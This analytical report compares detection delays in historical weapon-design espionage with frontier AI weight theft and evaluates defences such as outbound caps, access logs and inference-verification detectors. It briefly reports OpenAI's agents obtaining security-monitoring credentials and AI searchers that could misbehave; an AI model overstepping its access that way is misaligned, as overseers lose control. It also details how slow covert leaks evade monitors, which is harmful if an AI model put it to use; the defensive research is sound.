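AI developers evidently expect governments to try to steal from them. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported on 24 November that they were recruiting people from American intelligence agencies. Some developers may also know of thefts or breaches they have not announced. OpenAI told its staff about its forum breach but kept it from the public for another 15 months. A company that discovered a theft of weights in September 2025 and waited as long would not yet have announced it.

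## How the delays compare, and the effect of thefts never discovered

Twenty-two thefts, or groups of thefts, are dated well enough to compare. The delays below start from the first transfer of stolen material and are in years unless marked otherwise.

| Case | Recognition | Identification | Disclosure | How the theft came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | About 7½ | About 7½ | About 8 | Decrypted telegrams |
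| Greenglass | About 5 | About 5½ | About 5½ | Decrypted telegrams, then confessions |
| Hall | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 | About 51 | Decrypted telegrams |
| Rosenberg's ring, wartime | 7 to 9 | About 9 | About 9 | Decrypted telegrams, then a confession |
| Nunn May | Under 1 | Under 1 | About 1 | Defector |
| Lang, from September 1937 | About 2½ | About 2½ | 4 | Informant |
| Von Kármán's papers | About 3 | About 3 | About 35 | Informant |
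| Seborer | 9 to 11 | 9 to 11 | 73 to 75 | Informant |
| Bell | About 3 | About 3 | About 3 | Source or defector on the Polish side |
| Soviet collection programme | About 11 | From about 11 | About 12, in outline | Defector in place |
| Rotsch | Up to 17 | Up to 17 | Up to 18 | Defector in place |
| W-88 | At least 7 | No named thief | At least 11 | Walk-in's document |
| Chung | About 21 | About 21 | About 22½ | Search of another man's home |
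| F-35 intrusions reported in 2009 | Probably under 1 | Thief unproven | About 2 | Apparently the Air Force |
| BAE Systems | Up to 1½ | Unknown | About 4 | Unknown |
| Su Bin's group | About 3 | Up to 4½ | About 4½ | US government, first clue unknown |
| Australian subcontractor | Up to 4 months | Thief unknown | About 1¼ | Partner organisation |
| Ding's first uploads | 19 months | 19 months | Under 2 | Google's logs, after news from Beijing |
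| Ding's last upload | Under a week | Under a week | 3 months | Apparently Google's monitoring |
| LLaMA | Up to a week | Not publicly known | Up to a week | Copy posted online |
| Mistral's model | Probably days | Probably days | Probably days | Copy posted online |
| OpenAI's forum | Up to 4 months | Not publicly known | About 1½ | Unknown |

Some of these cases overlap. Greenglass belonged to Rosenberg's ring, for example, and Bell and Rotsch both supplied the Soviet collection programme.

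### Delay by route of discovery

In the first 13 cases, from Fuchs to Chung, the evidence of the theft always came from the thief's side, through a telegram, an official document, a defector or somebody the conspirators had trusted. The owner's guards, inventories and records never revealed it. Even the search that exposed Chung turned up a letter from the Chinese official he had been supplying. The median lag in these 13 cases is about seven years.

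The thefts discovered through telegrams went undetected for fairly similar periods, between four and nine years, because American codebreakers deciphered the telegrams between 1947 and 1950. Rosenberg's ring went undetected longer than Greenglass mainly because it started three or four years earlier, so the difference isn't evidence that the ring was more careful.

Thefts exposed by informants or defectors had both very short and very long delays. The delay was less than nine months for Nunn May and perhaps 17 years for Rotsch. In each case it ended when a Soviet official with access to the files changed sides, for reasons unrelated to anything the owner of the designs had done.

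The nine thefts from computer networks were discovered much sooner, with a median delay of about four months. Networks keep logs, unlike filing cabinets, and in several of these cases someone read them. But two of the nine came to light because the person who had the copy published it. All nine are also recent, so none could have a very long delay. If an engineer began copying files in 2010 and went undetected for as long as Chung did, the theft would not be discovered until 2031.

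The time from recognition to disclosure depended largely on whether there was a trial. Where prosecutors brought a thief to court over the designs, as with Lang, Fuchs, Bell, Chung and Ding, the public learned of the theft within about two years of the authorities recognizing it. Without such a trial, disclosure took about 32 years for von Kármán's papers, 45 for Hall and 64 for Seborer.

### How long American spies kept going

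Research on spies in general covers more cases. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, examined 209 Americans who had committed or attempted espionage or a related offence. Among those who started between 1947 and 1979, 37% spied for five years or more. The share fell to 26% among those who started in the 1980s and 18% among those who started from 1990 onwards. Herbig calls this decline "a heartening finding for counterespionage".

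Her percentages include people whom the authorities intercepted before they had passed anything on. Many of these cases were in the 1980s, when young servicemen short of money offered secrets to foreign embassies and usually failed. Without them, the share who lasted five years or more was 40% in the first group (25 of 62), 42% in the second (19 of 45) and 25% in the third (12 of 48), so there was no decline between the first two groups.

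The drop in the third group may be real, but some of it must be because Herbig's data stop in 2015. A spy who started in 1979 had 36 years in which to be discovered, while one who started in 2012 could not have spied for five years by the cutoff. Some long careers that began after 1990 were probably still going on when she counted, or had ended undetected.

Herbig's database grew from 117 people in 1992 to 150 in 2002, 173 in 2008 and 209 by 2015. Some of the 36 people added after 2008 had spied before then but became known only later.

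The length of a spy's career is also only a rough guide to how long a theft went undiscovered. An engineer who sells one set of drawings and then stops has had a short career, even if 20 years pass before anyone finds out. Many of the 209 stole things other than designs. John Walker, for example, whose arrest in 1985 led to the founding of PERSEREC, had sold the US Navy's communications secrets for 20 years.

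Studies of this kind also leave out many people who steal designs. Herbig counts only American citizens, so Klaus Fuchs would be missing even if her period had begun earlier. Taylor and Snow, who compiled about 40 facts on each of a set of American spies from public sources, leave out foreign agents unless they became American citizens and were caught. They also state that "undetected traitors are not included". Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more cases that nobody has uncovered, which is very likely true but cannot be established from her data.

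### How long intruders stay in company networks

The usual source of figures on computer intrusions is Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google that publishes data from its investigations each year. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time, the time between intrusion and detection, of 14 days for the cases it investigated in 2025.

That median is a poor guide to the theft of designs, because Mandiant investigates all kinds of crime. Many intruders want a ransom and have to announce themselves to get it, which pulls the overall median down. In ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim 44% of the time. The median for cyber espionage was 122 days, almost nine times as long.

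Here too, the delay depended on who discovered the intrusion. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) gives Mandiant's median delay as nine days when the victim detected the intruder and 25 days when an outsider raised the alarm. Victims found the evidence first in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. None of the owners in the 13 older design thefts found it first.

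These figures come from Mandiant, which sells investigations and security products and recommends more monitoring in its report. Its clients may not be typical either, since they can afford to hire it. The more serious limitation is that companies can hire Mandiant to investigate an intrusion only after somebody has detected it, so the figures leave out intrusions that nobody detected.

The recorded delays leave out intrusions that were never discovered. BRICKSTORM, one of the longest-lasting malicious programs in the report, stayed in victims' systems for an average of 393 days, while companies commonly keep their logs for 90. In an intrusion of that length, the logs from roughly the first ten months would be gone by the time of discovery. Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting arm, explains in *M-Trends 2026* that the software sits on network devices that can't run normal security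 tools and have very little storage. Investigators may therefore find few traces of an intruder, and they have probably missed some intrusions entirely.

The overall median also rose, from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributes largely to long espionage cases and to North Koreans who get jobs as remote IT workers under false identities. An increase like this can be good news, because investigators who get better at finding intruders who have been inside for a year add more long cases to the data. That raises the median even if security has not got worse.

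### How right truncation shortens the average

The average delay for the older spy cases also rose as more thefts were discovered. At the end of 1949, a well-informed American's list of design thefts would have included Lang and Nunn May, with an average delay of about a year and a half. A year later it would also have included Fuchs, Greenglass and Rosenberg's ring, and the average would have been nearly five years. With von Kármán's papers, Hall and Seborer added, the average is now a little over five years. All eight thefts had started by the summer of 1948, so a complete list at the end of 1949 would have included all of them.

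The list is right-truncated because it can include only discovered thefts. The thefts missing from it at any given date tend to be those with the longest delays.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Suppose spies steal five designs a year for 20 years, 100 in all. Suppose also that the true lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years, which means that each undiscovered theft has the same chance of coming to light every year, about 5%, however old it is. The probability that someone has discovered a theft within *a* years is then

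1 − e^(−a/20)

For a theft from the first year of the period, this comes to about 63% by the end. For one from the middle it is 39%, and for one from the last year it is less than 5%. Averaging over all ages from 0 to 20 years gives

(1/20) ∫₀²⁰ (1 − e^(−a/20)) da = 1/e ≈ 0.37

So the owners have discovered about 37 of the 100 thefts by the end of the period. To get the average lag of those 37, add up the lags that were short enough to fit into the time available. Per theft committed, this sum is

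(1/20) ∫₀²⁰ [20 − (a + 20)e^(−a/20)] da = 20(3/e − 1) ≈ 2.07 years

Of the 100 thefts, 37 are discovered, with delays that total about 207 years and average about 5.6 years. The true mean is 20 years. An official who looked only at solved cases would conclude that thefts take five or six years to discover, and would probably assume that most had been discovered.

The average among discovered thefts also responds very weakly to the true lag. With the same 20 years of evenly spaced thefts, other true means give these results:

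| True mean lag | Share discovered by the end | Average lag of the discovered thefts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 75% | 3.5 years |
| 10 years | 57% | 4.8 years |
| 20 years | 37% | 5.6 years |
| 100 years | 9% | 6.4 years |

The average in this example cannot go above 6.7 years, a third of the period, however long the true lags are. If the true mean rises from 20 years to 100, the average the official sees rises by less than ten months. With only 37 cases, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

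Real spies work at an uneven rate, and the chance of discovery varies. It jumps when a codebreaker or a defector exposes a dozen people at once, and it presumably falls as witnesses die and logs expire. The example can't be used to estimate how far off the averages for the 22 cases are, but it shows that an average of a few years is compatible with most thefts still being undiscovered.

### Thefts that nobody will ever find

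Statisticians can partly correct for truncation. If they know when each discovered theft took place, they can work out the longest lag it could have had and still be in the data. They can then look for the distribution of lags that best fits those cases. This works reasonably well if they have plenty of cases and have guessed the general shape of the distribution correctly.

But the correction can't recover the thefts that would never come to light. Suppose that a share *p* of all thefts will be discovered eventually, and that among these the lags have the density *f* and the cumulative distribution *F*. For a theft committed *a* years ago, the chance of discovery after a lag of exactly *l* is proportional to *p·f(l)*, and the chance that anyone has discovered it by now is *p·F(a)*. Since only discovered thefts are in the data, what a statistician sees is the ratio

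p·f(l) / p·F(a) = f(l) / F(a)

The *p* cancels. The recorded lags look the same whether nearly every theft comes to light in the end or hardly any do.

If the example also included 900 thefts that nobody will ever discover because the spies were so careful, the owners would still discover about 37 thefts, with an average lag of 5.6 years. The share discovered would fall from 37% to less than 4%, but the files would be the same. More cases of the same kind would not help show the difference, because those thefts would also have been discovered.

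The earliest theft in the record, that of the Norden bombsight design, took place 89 years ago, so the record contains no information about longer delays. A theft that would take 150 years to discover cannot yet be distinguished from one that will never be discovered.

### Why slow cases become famous

Truncation makes the recorded lags too short, while uneven publicity distorts them in the opposite direction. A theft that lasts for decades leads to a trial, a book and sometimes a new government office, as Walker's case did, but one that the owner stops within a week is often handled as a personnel matter.

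Herbig's figures give some idea of how many spies caught quickly are missing from the 22 cases. The authorities intercepted 54 of her 209 Americans, about a quarter, before they passed anything on, and none of the 22 cases ended that early. In the 1980s, more than half of those who tried to spy either failed to pass anything on or spied for less than a year. Even these figures include only people whose cases became public.

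Some thefts that are caught quickly become public only by accident. If Ding had copied nothing before his last upload, the case would probably have ended with his signed statement to Google, and outsiders would not know that the company had caught anyone. Governments have more formal ways of closing a case quietly. Herbig notes that they let some suspected spies retire or leave the military. Prosecutors often accept a guilty plea to a lesser charge, such as mishandling documents, partly to keep counterintelligence methods out of open court.

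Older thefts are also more likely to be publicly known because archives open over time, which is how Seborer's case became known. Governments presumably know of thefts from the 1990s and 2000s that will appear in archives around 2060. Some of those thefts will have been discovered quickly and others after long delays.

Researchers can't assume that the two distortions cancel out, because nobody knows the size of either. Publicity also can't make up for truncation, because an undiscovered theft gets no publicity.

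### What the thief's own records can add

The obvious way around this problem is to use the thief's records. If researchers could draw a random sample of thefts from a foreign intelligence service's files, they could fairly estimate the share discovered by checking how many the victims already knew about. The decrypted Soviet telegrams are the closest public equivalent, but they are far from a random sample.

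David Hatch, a historian at the NSA, reports in *When Intelligence Made a Difference* (2022) that codebreakers could read only about 2,000 of some 8,000 KGB messages from the period (25%) and about 500 of some 7,000 from Soviet military intelligence (7%). Many of the translations also have large gaps.

According to the NSA's formerly secret history of Venona, the codebreakers translated 1.8% of the messages that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1942, 15% of those from 1943, 48.6% from 1944 and 4.2% from 1945. They translated 1.5% of the Washington office's messages from 1945. The differences mostly reflect how many messages the army had copied and how many of those used pages of random digits that the KGB had printed twice.

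The best-known spies' chances of being identified from telegrams depended on when the messages were sent and which service sent them. The telegrams that exposed Fuchs and named Hall and Sarant all come from New York in 1944. If the KGB mentioned an agent in three messages, each with the average chance of being readable, the codebreakers would have had about an 86% chance of reading at least one in the New York traffic of 1944, but only about 12% in 1945. For an agent of military intelligence, at the overall rate of 7%, the chance would have been about 20%. The real odds would have differed somewhat because readable messages came in clusters. Seborer, who may have started out with military intelligence, was discovered through an informant.

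The army kept its copies of the unread messages, and thousands remain unread more than 80 years after the spies handed over the material. An unread message counts as a first indication, so some of these may be first indications of other design thefts. Most will stay unread because the random digits that protect them came from pages without a duplicate.

The NSA ended its work on the Venona messages in 1980. According to the agency's *Venona Story*, the last phase still produced 39 first-time translations, some of them significant, but the agency concluded that the messages had become too old to investigate. The decision made financial sense, but it meant that any theft recorded only in those messages lost what was probably its best chance of discovery.

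Investigators could read a message and still fail to identify the spy. In their book *Venona* (1999), Haynes and Klehr counted 349 American citizens and residents in the telegrams who had covert ties to Soviet intelligence. Nearly 200 of them, more than half, remained known only by cover names. Most of the unidentified cover names in the New York messages appear three times or fewer, which gave the FBI few details to match with a real person.

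These 200 fall between discovered and undiscovered. If one of them had handed over designs, the authorities could recognise the theft but not identify the thief, as with the W-88. Some were identified later. The Wilson Center's *Vassiliev Notebooks and Venona Index Concordance* (2014) combines the telegrams with a Russian researcher's notes from KGB files, the same notes that revealed who PERS was. Even with both sources, many of the cover names in it remain unidentified.

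The total of 349 includes many people who supplied political information or helped with recruitment and never touched a weapon design. In its internal history, the NSA warned that a name in the messages did not prove for certain that the person had secretly worked for the Soviets. The KGB also changed its agents' cover names and sometimes gave an old one to someone else. Haynes and Klehr mention the atomic spies Fogel and Pers in separate passages, but both cover names later turned out to belong to one man, Russell McNutt.

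### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists have a method for counting animals they can't see, called capture-recapture. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches 100, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches another 100 and finds that 25 have marks. If the marked fish have mixed with the others, a quarter of all the fish in the lake must be marked, so the lake holds about 400. In general, if the first catch has *n₁* animals, the second has *n₂* and *m* appear in both, the total is

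N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

The method also works with lists of people, and two lists of Soviet spies in America seem suitable. One comes from the telegrams and the other from Elizabeth Bentley, the courier who went to the FBI in 1945. The formula uses the number of names on each list and the number on both to estimate the total number of spies, including those on neither list.

The estimate is reliable only if being on one list does not change a person's chances of being on the other. Bentley's list and the list from the telegrams are far from independent. She had worked for the KGB, and most of the translated telegrams from the United States were the KGB's, so both sources cover much the same networks. Her evidence also helped to identify people in the telegrams. The FBI made most of its identifications by searching its own files, which included her statement from November 1945 onward. A person she had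 named was easier to recognise behind a cover name than someone she had never heard of. The overlap is therefore too large, and the formula underestimates the total.

According to the NSA's history, the telegrams confirmed much of what Bentley said. That is good evidence that she told the truth, but the recurrence of the same names does not show that the FBI had identified nearly everyone involved.

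Differences in how likely spies are to be listed cause the same error even when the lists are compiled independently. Suppose there are 400 spies. A hundred are busy and well connected, and each has a 60% chance of appearing on any given list. The other 300 are quiet, and each has a 5% chance. Each list will then have about 75 names, 60 of busy spies and 15 of quiet ones. About 37 names will be on both lists, nearly all of them busy spies. The formula gives 75 × 75 / 37, or about 150. That is about 250 too low, and most of the uncounted are quiet spies, the ones investigators would most like to find.

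The estimate can also be too large. When an intelligence service learns that a courier has defected, it may drop the agents she knew, and their names will then be missing from its later telegrams. That reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. This probably had little effect in Bentley's case, because most of the readable telegrams date from before she went to the FBI.

With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them, but they still have to assume that every spy had some chance of appearing on at least one list. An agent whose service never used the telegraph, and whose only contact never defected, isn't counted in *n₁*, *n₂* or *m*, just as thefts that nobody ever discovers are missing from the recorded lags.

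The public record doesn't allow even a poor estimate for Chinese thefts. As far as outsiders know, the walk-in's 1995 document identified no source. The letter found in Chi Mak's home identified Mak and Chung. No name appears in both, so *m* is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

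## Noticing the theft of frontier model weights

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier model weights, so there is no recorded delay. An estimate has to start with which causes of delay in the weapon and aircraft cases would also apply to weights, and how well developers can monitor the computers that hold them.

### Where the comparison with blueprints holds

Copying weights leaves the original file in place, just as Hermann Lang's tracing left the Norden drawings available for work the next day. After such a theft, the developer can keep improving and selling the model without noticing any difference.

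An incomplete copy of the weights is worth much less than an incomplete set of drawings. Each drawing is useful by itself, so a spy caught halfway has still delivered half of them. A model missing a third of its weights would probably produce nonsense. The thief needs nearly the whole file, so a developer can still prevent the theft by noticing the copying before it finishes, a chance that the owners of weapon and aircraft designs rarely had.

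A thief also doesn't need a factory to use stolen weights. Soviet industry took several years to turn stolen radar plans into radars, but a thief with the right software and a dozen or two high-end AI chips could have a very large model running within days.

The owner of a stolen model can't discover the theft by seeing the copy, as victims of weapon and aircraft design theft sometimes could. A copied aircraft can be seen when it flies, and American analysts could compare Soviet missile silos with their own. A thief can run a model indoors, and a satellite photograph of a data centre looks the same whichever model is running there. If the thief uses the model to write software or break into networks, outsiders may see the results but will have trouble telling which model produced them.

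Fewer people also need to know about the theft of a model. The Soviet collection programme needed a large bureaucracy, and one man in it exposed the whole effort. A few dozen people could steal and run a model. To benefit much from the model, a government would have to let many more engineers use it, and any of them might defect. But the government could tell them that one of its own laboratories had trained it.

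### How long the copying would take

The thief's main difficulty is the size of the file. Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual learned numbers, each stored in one byte. A byte is eight bits, so at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second the transfer takes

1.05 × 10¹² × 8 / 10⁹ = 8,400 seconds

or about 2.3 hours. At 1 megabit a second, a thousand times slower, it takes about 97 days. With the faster connection, a thief could start after the staff had gone home and finish before midnight. With the slower one, the security team would have more than three months to notice. Compression could shorten both times considerably.

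A model with customers has to send them answers, which limits how low the developer can set the speed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. That averages about 93 megabits a second, and an intruder who took over all of it could get the whole file out in about a day. The developer could not limit this to 1 megabit a second without cutting off nearly all its customers. It might be able to set that limit for a model that only its own researchers use.

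| Outbound speed | Time to send 1.05 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.3 hours |
| 93 megabits a second (1,000 gigabytes a day) | 25 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.7 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 97 days |

### Limits on outbound data

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on the data that could flow out of the systems holding its weights. Unusual traffic can reveal an attempted theft, and the company's security systems can then block it. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out before anyone noticed.

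To set the limits, the company had to work out what data was leaving and why, and that knowledge may be as useful as the limits. A developer that doesn't know its normal traffic is as poorly equipped to notice copying as the officials who didn't know which drawings of the Norden bombsight existed.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers, has proposed a much stricter version. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would keep the weights in isolated clusters of computers called Weight Enclaves. Hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave at a rate so low that copying a model would take impractically long "even if attempts go undetected".

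A cap like this protects the weights but does not detect a theft in progress. The draft therefore also requires monitoring, with the cap as a last resort if the monitoring fails.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. They suggest reducing the output, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. A courier could hide such a drive in a coat pocket, whereas Nikolaus Ritter needed an umbrella to hide stolen designs. The courier would also need the encryption key, but it is short enough to write on a piece of paper.

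### Access logs

Developers can also record who opens the files. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or must convince a colleague that the access is justified.

Most entries in such a log record legitimate access. Servers load the weights before they start answering customers' questions, and engineers copy them for testing and backups. A thief who follows an approved procedure leaves an entry that looks just as routine, as William Perl's receipt did.

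Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of January 2027 for keeping central records of all the company's critical AI development work and using AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage by human insiders or misbehaving AI models. This could help with the failure that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, when different OpenAI staff each dealt with one part of the evidence. However, central records would also give an intruder a single place to attack, and the AI searching them could also misbehave.

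How long a developer keeps its logs also matters. If it keeps them for the usual 90 days and a thief copies the model at 1 megabit a second, the records of the first week of copying will be gone by the time the thief finishes.

A developer that responds quickly to a breach may still need an outsider to report it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors had improper access to Anthropic's models for several weeks, until an outside tip in April 2026. Anthropic contained the access to its Mythos Preview model within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.

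### Weights hidden in a model's answers

An intruder who controls the servers that run a model could hide small pieces of the weights in the wording of a great many ordinary answers, for an accomplice posing as a customer to collect. This would avoid sending one suspiciously large file.

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds at which weights could leak. A fast leak finishes before anyone can intervene, for instance when 10,000 servers each send out a ten-thousandth of the model. An intermediate leak takes days or weeks, which gives the security team time to detect it and respond. A slow leak takes months or years, and by the end the model may no longer be worth having. Their system is meant to force a thief to either leak the weights slowly or get caught.

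A developer can check whether stolen weights are being hidden in a model's answers by repeating its own computations. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and chooses each one partly at random. The random choices all follow from a starting number called the seed, so a second computer with the same model, question and seed should produce the same answer. The developer logs every answer and repeats a random sample of them on a separate, trusted server. If an intruder has changed the wording of a sampled answer to carry data, some tokens won't match.

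Honest answers don't always match either, because tiny rounding differences between computers can change the outcome of a close choice. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested four models and found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, which is too many for a developer to investigate every one.

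Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each token is to result from rounding, and accept the likely ones. They can then calculate the most that a thief could hide without detection. Where the system would accept *k* tokens at some point in an answer, the thief can convey at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two.

For the largest model tested, the limit was less than 0.5% of what an intruder could otherwise send, which makes the theft more than 200 times slower. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model from a system with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The tested models had 3 to 30 billion parameters, so applying the result to a trillion-parameter model is an extrapolation.

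They give the false alarm rate as below one in 100 in one place and one in 10,000 in another. At roughly four bytes per token, 1,000 gigabytes of text a day is 250 billion tokens. If the developer checked them all, even the lower rate would produce 25 million false alarms a day.

Fortunately, it doesn't have to check them all. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, the chance that a random sample of 460 includes at least one of them is

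1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 99%

The system would still have to recognise that answer as suspicious, which is the harder part.

In 2025 Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine the evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with theirs, first tried the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first token the 2025 system would classify as dangerous. It flagged nearly all honest traffic and missed the simpler of the two kinds of leak they tested.

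Their own detector keeps a running score that starts at 1. An answer with a suspicious mismatch raises the score, an answer without one tends to lower it, and the alarm sounds at 200. If nothing is wrong, the score behaves like the money of a gambler whose bets are fair or slightly unfavourable. His chance of ever turning $1 into $200 is at most one in 200, however long he plays. Allowing another one in 200 for mistakes in setting up the detector, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, even if the developer checks the score after every answer for years. This limit holds only while the mix of questions and the software stay as they were at setup.

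The detector caught the simpler leaks in every simulated run, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. It did less well against an intruder who knew more about the server's random choices. It caught the faster leaks of this kind with two of the models, but almost none within 250 answers with the other two, including the model behind the headline result of 2025. Watching for longer might not help much, because these two models produce so many mismatches even without a theft that a careful thief adds little to them.

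The leaks that escaped detection were extremely slow. The fastest on the 2025 paper's model carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, sending out the 1.05-terabyte model would take about 280 trillion tokens, or about three years of the entire output of a service that produces 1,000 gigabytes a day. That is probably too slow to steal a frontier model. But it is easily fast enough for small secrets, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note, and those could include the key to an encrypted drive.

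All these results depend on the intruder controlling only the servers that run the model. Rinberg and colleagues assume that he can't tamper with the trusted server or the logs, predict which answers the developer will check, or influence the random numbers. They also assume that he can't signal in other ways, such as by varying the time between answers, and that nobody steals a backup or walks out with a drive. The 2026 incident at OpenAI gives some reason to doubt the first assumption, since the company's agents obtained credentials for its security monitoring.

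### RAND's security levels and what followed

The usual scale for these defences dates from 2024, when RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional criminals looking for easy opportunities.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations.
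5. Most of those organisations' top-priority operations.

The levels measure which attackers a developer can keep out, not how soon it would notice one who got in. A developer at the third level might well stop a dishonest employee from stealing a file, but might never learn that a foreign intelligence service had taken it.

Anthropic designed its May 2025 protections mainly against sophisticated attackers without state backing, so the protections are closer to the third level than the fifth. The SL5 Task Force, founded two months earlier, is named after the fifth level. Its draft describes the opponent as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach the fifth level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft focuses on what takes longest to prepare, such as secure buildings and chips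 with the right security features.

Developers may need such protection sooner. In a May 2026 update to its roadmap, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. This is consistent with the task force's dates, but it suggests that some very valuable models will exist before the defences do. Anthropic expected its existing protections to stop most attackers, but wrote that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

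In July 2026 RAND extended its scale to the methods and know-how behind the models. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a thief can pick up some of these in a brief conversation or by looking at a screen. Limits on outbound data don't prevent this. A developer could greatly slow the theft of its weights while someone with a recorder in a conference room learned how to train a similar model.

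### Recognising a stolen model in public

If a thief releases a model or sells access to it, the owner has another chance to notice, as Mistral did when a copy of its model appeared on Hugging Face. Developers can watermark the weights in advance to help them recognise a stolen copy. If every authorised copy carries a different watermark, they can also tell from a recovered file which copy leaked.

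Usually, though, the owner could query the suspicious model but not inspect its file. Rinberg and colleagues describe statistical tests that compare a service's answers with those of a known model over many questions. Researchers developed these tests to check whether a company is running the model it advertises, and an owner could try them on a rival's model. But the thief could train the stolen model further, which would change its answers. Close similarity would be a good reason to investigate but would prove little, since the rival might only have distilled the owner's model.

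None of this would catch a government that ran the model only on its own computers.

### What governments could tell developers

The evidence in all 13 of the older cases came from the thief's side, which AI developers are badly placed to watch. They can't lawfully intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages, and they are unlikely to recruit an insider like the KGB's Vladimir Vetrov. If a state took weights without setting off an alarm, the developer would probably have to learn of it from an intelligence agency.

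Intelligence agencies have good reasons to hesitate before warning a developer, as the Americans did with the Venona telegrams. If the developer suddenly replaced its security systems, the thief might guess that somebody had revealed the theft.

A useful warning could be very short, however. The news from Beijing about Linwei Ding was enough to prompt Google to check its logs again. An agency could pass on a date or the name of a server without revealing how it knew, and the developer could then search its own records if it still had them. If a company deletes its logs after 90 days, even a four-month delay, like the one before the warning reached the Australian subcontractor, would be too long.

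Some proposals would involve governments more closely. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by the team behind RAND's 2024 report, published by the think tank Institute for Progress, calls for a national effort to reach the fifth level. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether developers can vet their staff well enough without government information or new laws. If governments shared information about job applicants with developers, they could presumably use the same arrangement to warn them about thefts.

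Developers also have to tell the government about breaches. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the breach of its forum in 2023. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) classed the unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A category like that could support a duty to report, but developers can report only the thefts they have noticed.

### How long stolen weights stay useful

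Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, if someone stole the leading closed model on the day of its release, an equally good one would be free to download about four months later. Weapon designs keep their value far longer. The W-88 was still the most advanced American warhead when the CIA learned that China had information on it.

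A delay that would be short for a weapon design could therefore last the whole useful life of a stolen model. Mandiant's median time to discover an espionage intrusion is 122 days, about as long as the four-month lead. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's theft, nearly five times as long as that lead.

The time a thief spends copying the weights shortens his lead. At 1 gigabit a second, he loses only a few hours. At 1 megabit a second, copying the complete model takes 97 days and leaves him a lead of about 25 days. If he has to hide the weights in the model's answers and needs more than 200 days, his lead will run out before he finishes. Limiting outbound data can therefore make a theft nearly worthless even if the developer never notices it.

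The four months may understate what a thief gains. Epoch's figure compares public models, and a developer may use a better one internally for some time before releasing it. The thief could also use the stolen model to help build his own, and so benefit from the theft for longer. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to be those that automate AI research, and a few months with one of those might be worth more than several years with an ordinary model.

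Late discovery also lets thieves keep using the same route, as Rosenberg's ring did. If a company releases a new model every few months, an intruder who goes unnoticed for 19 months could steal several models, each while it was still ahead of the free alternatives.

### Whether a long delay is likely

There are good reasons to think a theft of weights would not go unnoticed for years. A terabyte leaving a well-monitored network is much more conspicuous than a few dozen pages in Dongfan Chung's briefcase. Developers know which files they most need to protect, and they can use software to monitor those files continuously. The owners in the 13 older cases had nothing comparable, so their median of seven years is a poor forecast of how long a developer would take to discover a theft over a link it monitors.

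The argument is much weaker if the thief avoids the network link or controls the records. A capable state could alter the logs, recruit an engineer whose job includes copying weights, or steal a backup. Carrying a drive out of the building leaves no entry in the network's records. The developer would then see no sign of a theft.

The two arguments are about different thieves, and both are probably right. If so, the delays would fall into two groups, and an average across them would not be typical of either. Some thefts would be discovered within days or months because the records revealed them. The rest could remain hidden for years or permanently, since after the logs expire the evidence would have to come from the thief's side, as it did for Fuchs and Chung.

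Developers can learn more about the first group without waiting for real thefts. The draft SL5 standard calls for regular exfiltration tests, in which a developer tries to get protected data out past its own defences. If the testers copied a worthless file as large as a model without warning the security team, they could count the days until somebody noticed. The testers would know about every simulated theft, including those the security team never found, so the results would avoid the truncation that distorts the historical record. However, the tests would measure the delay only for thieves about as skilled as the testers.
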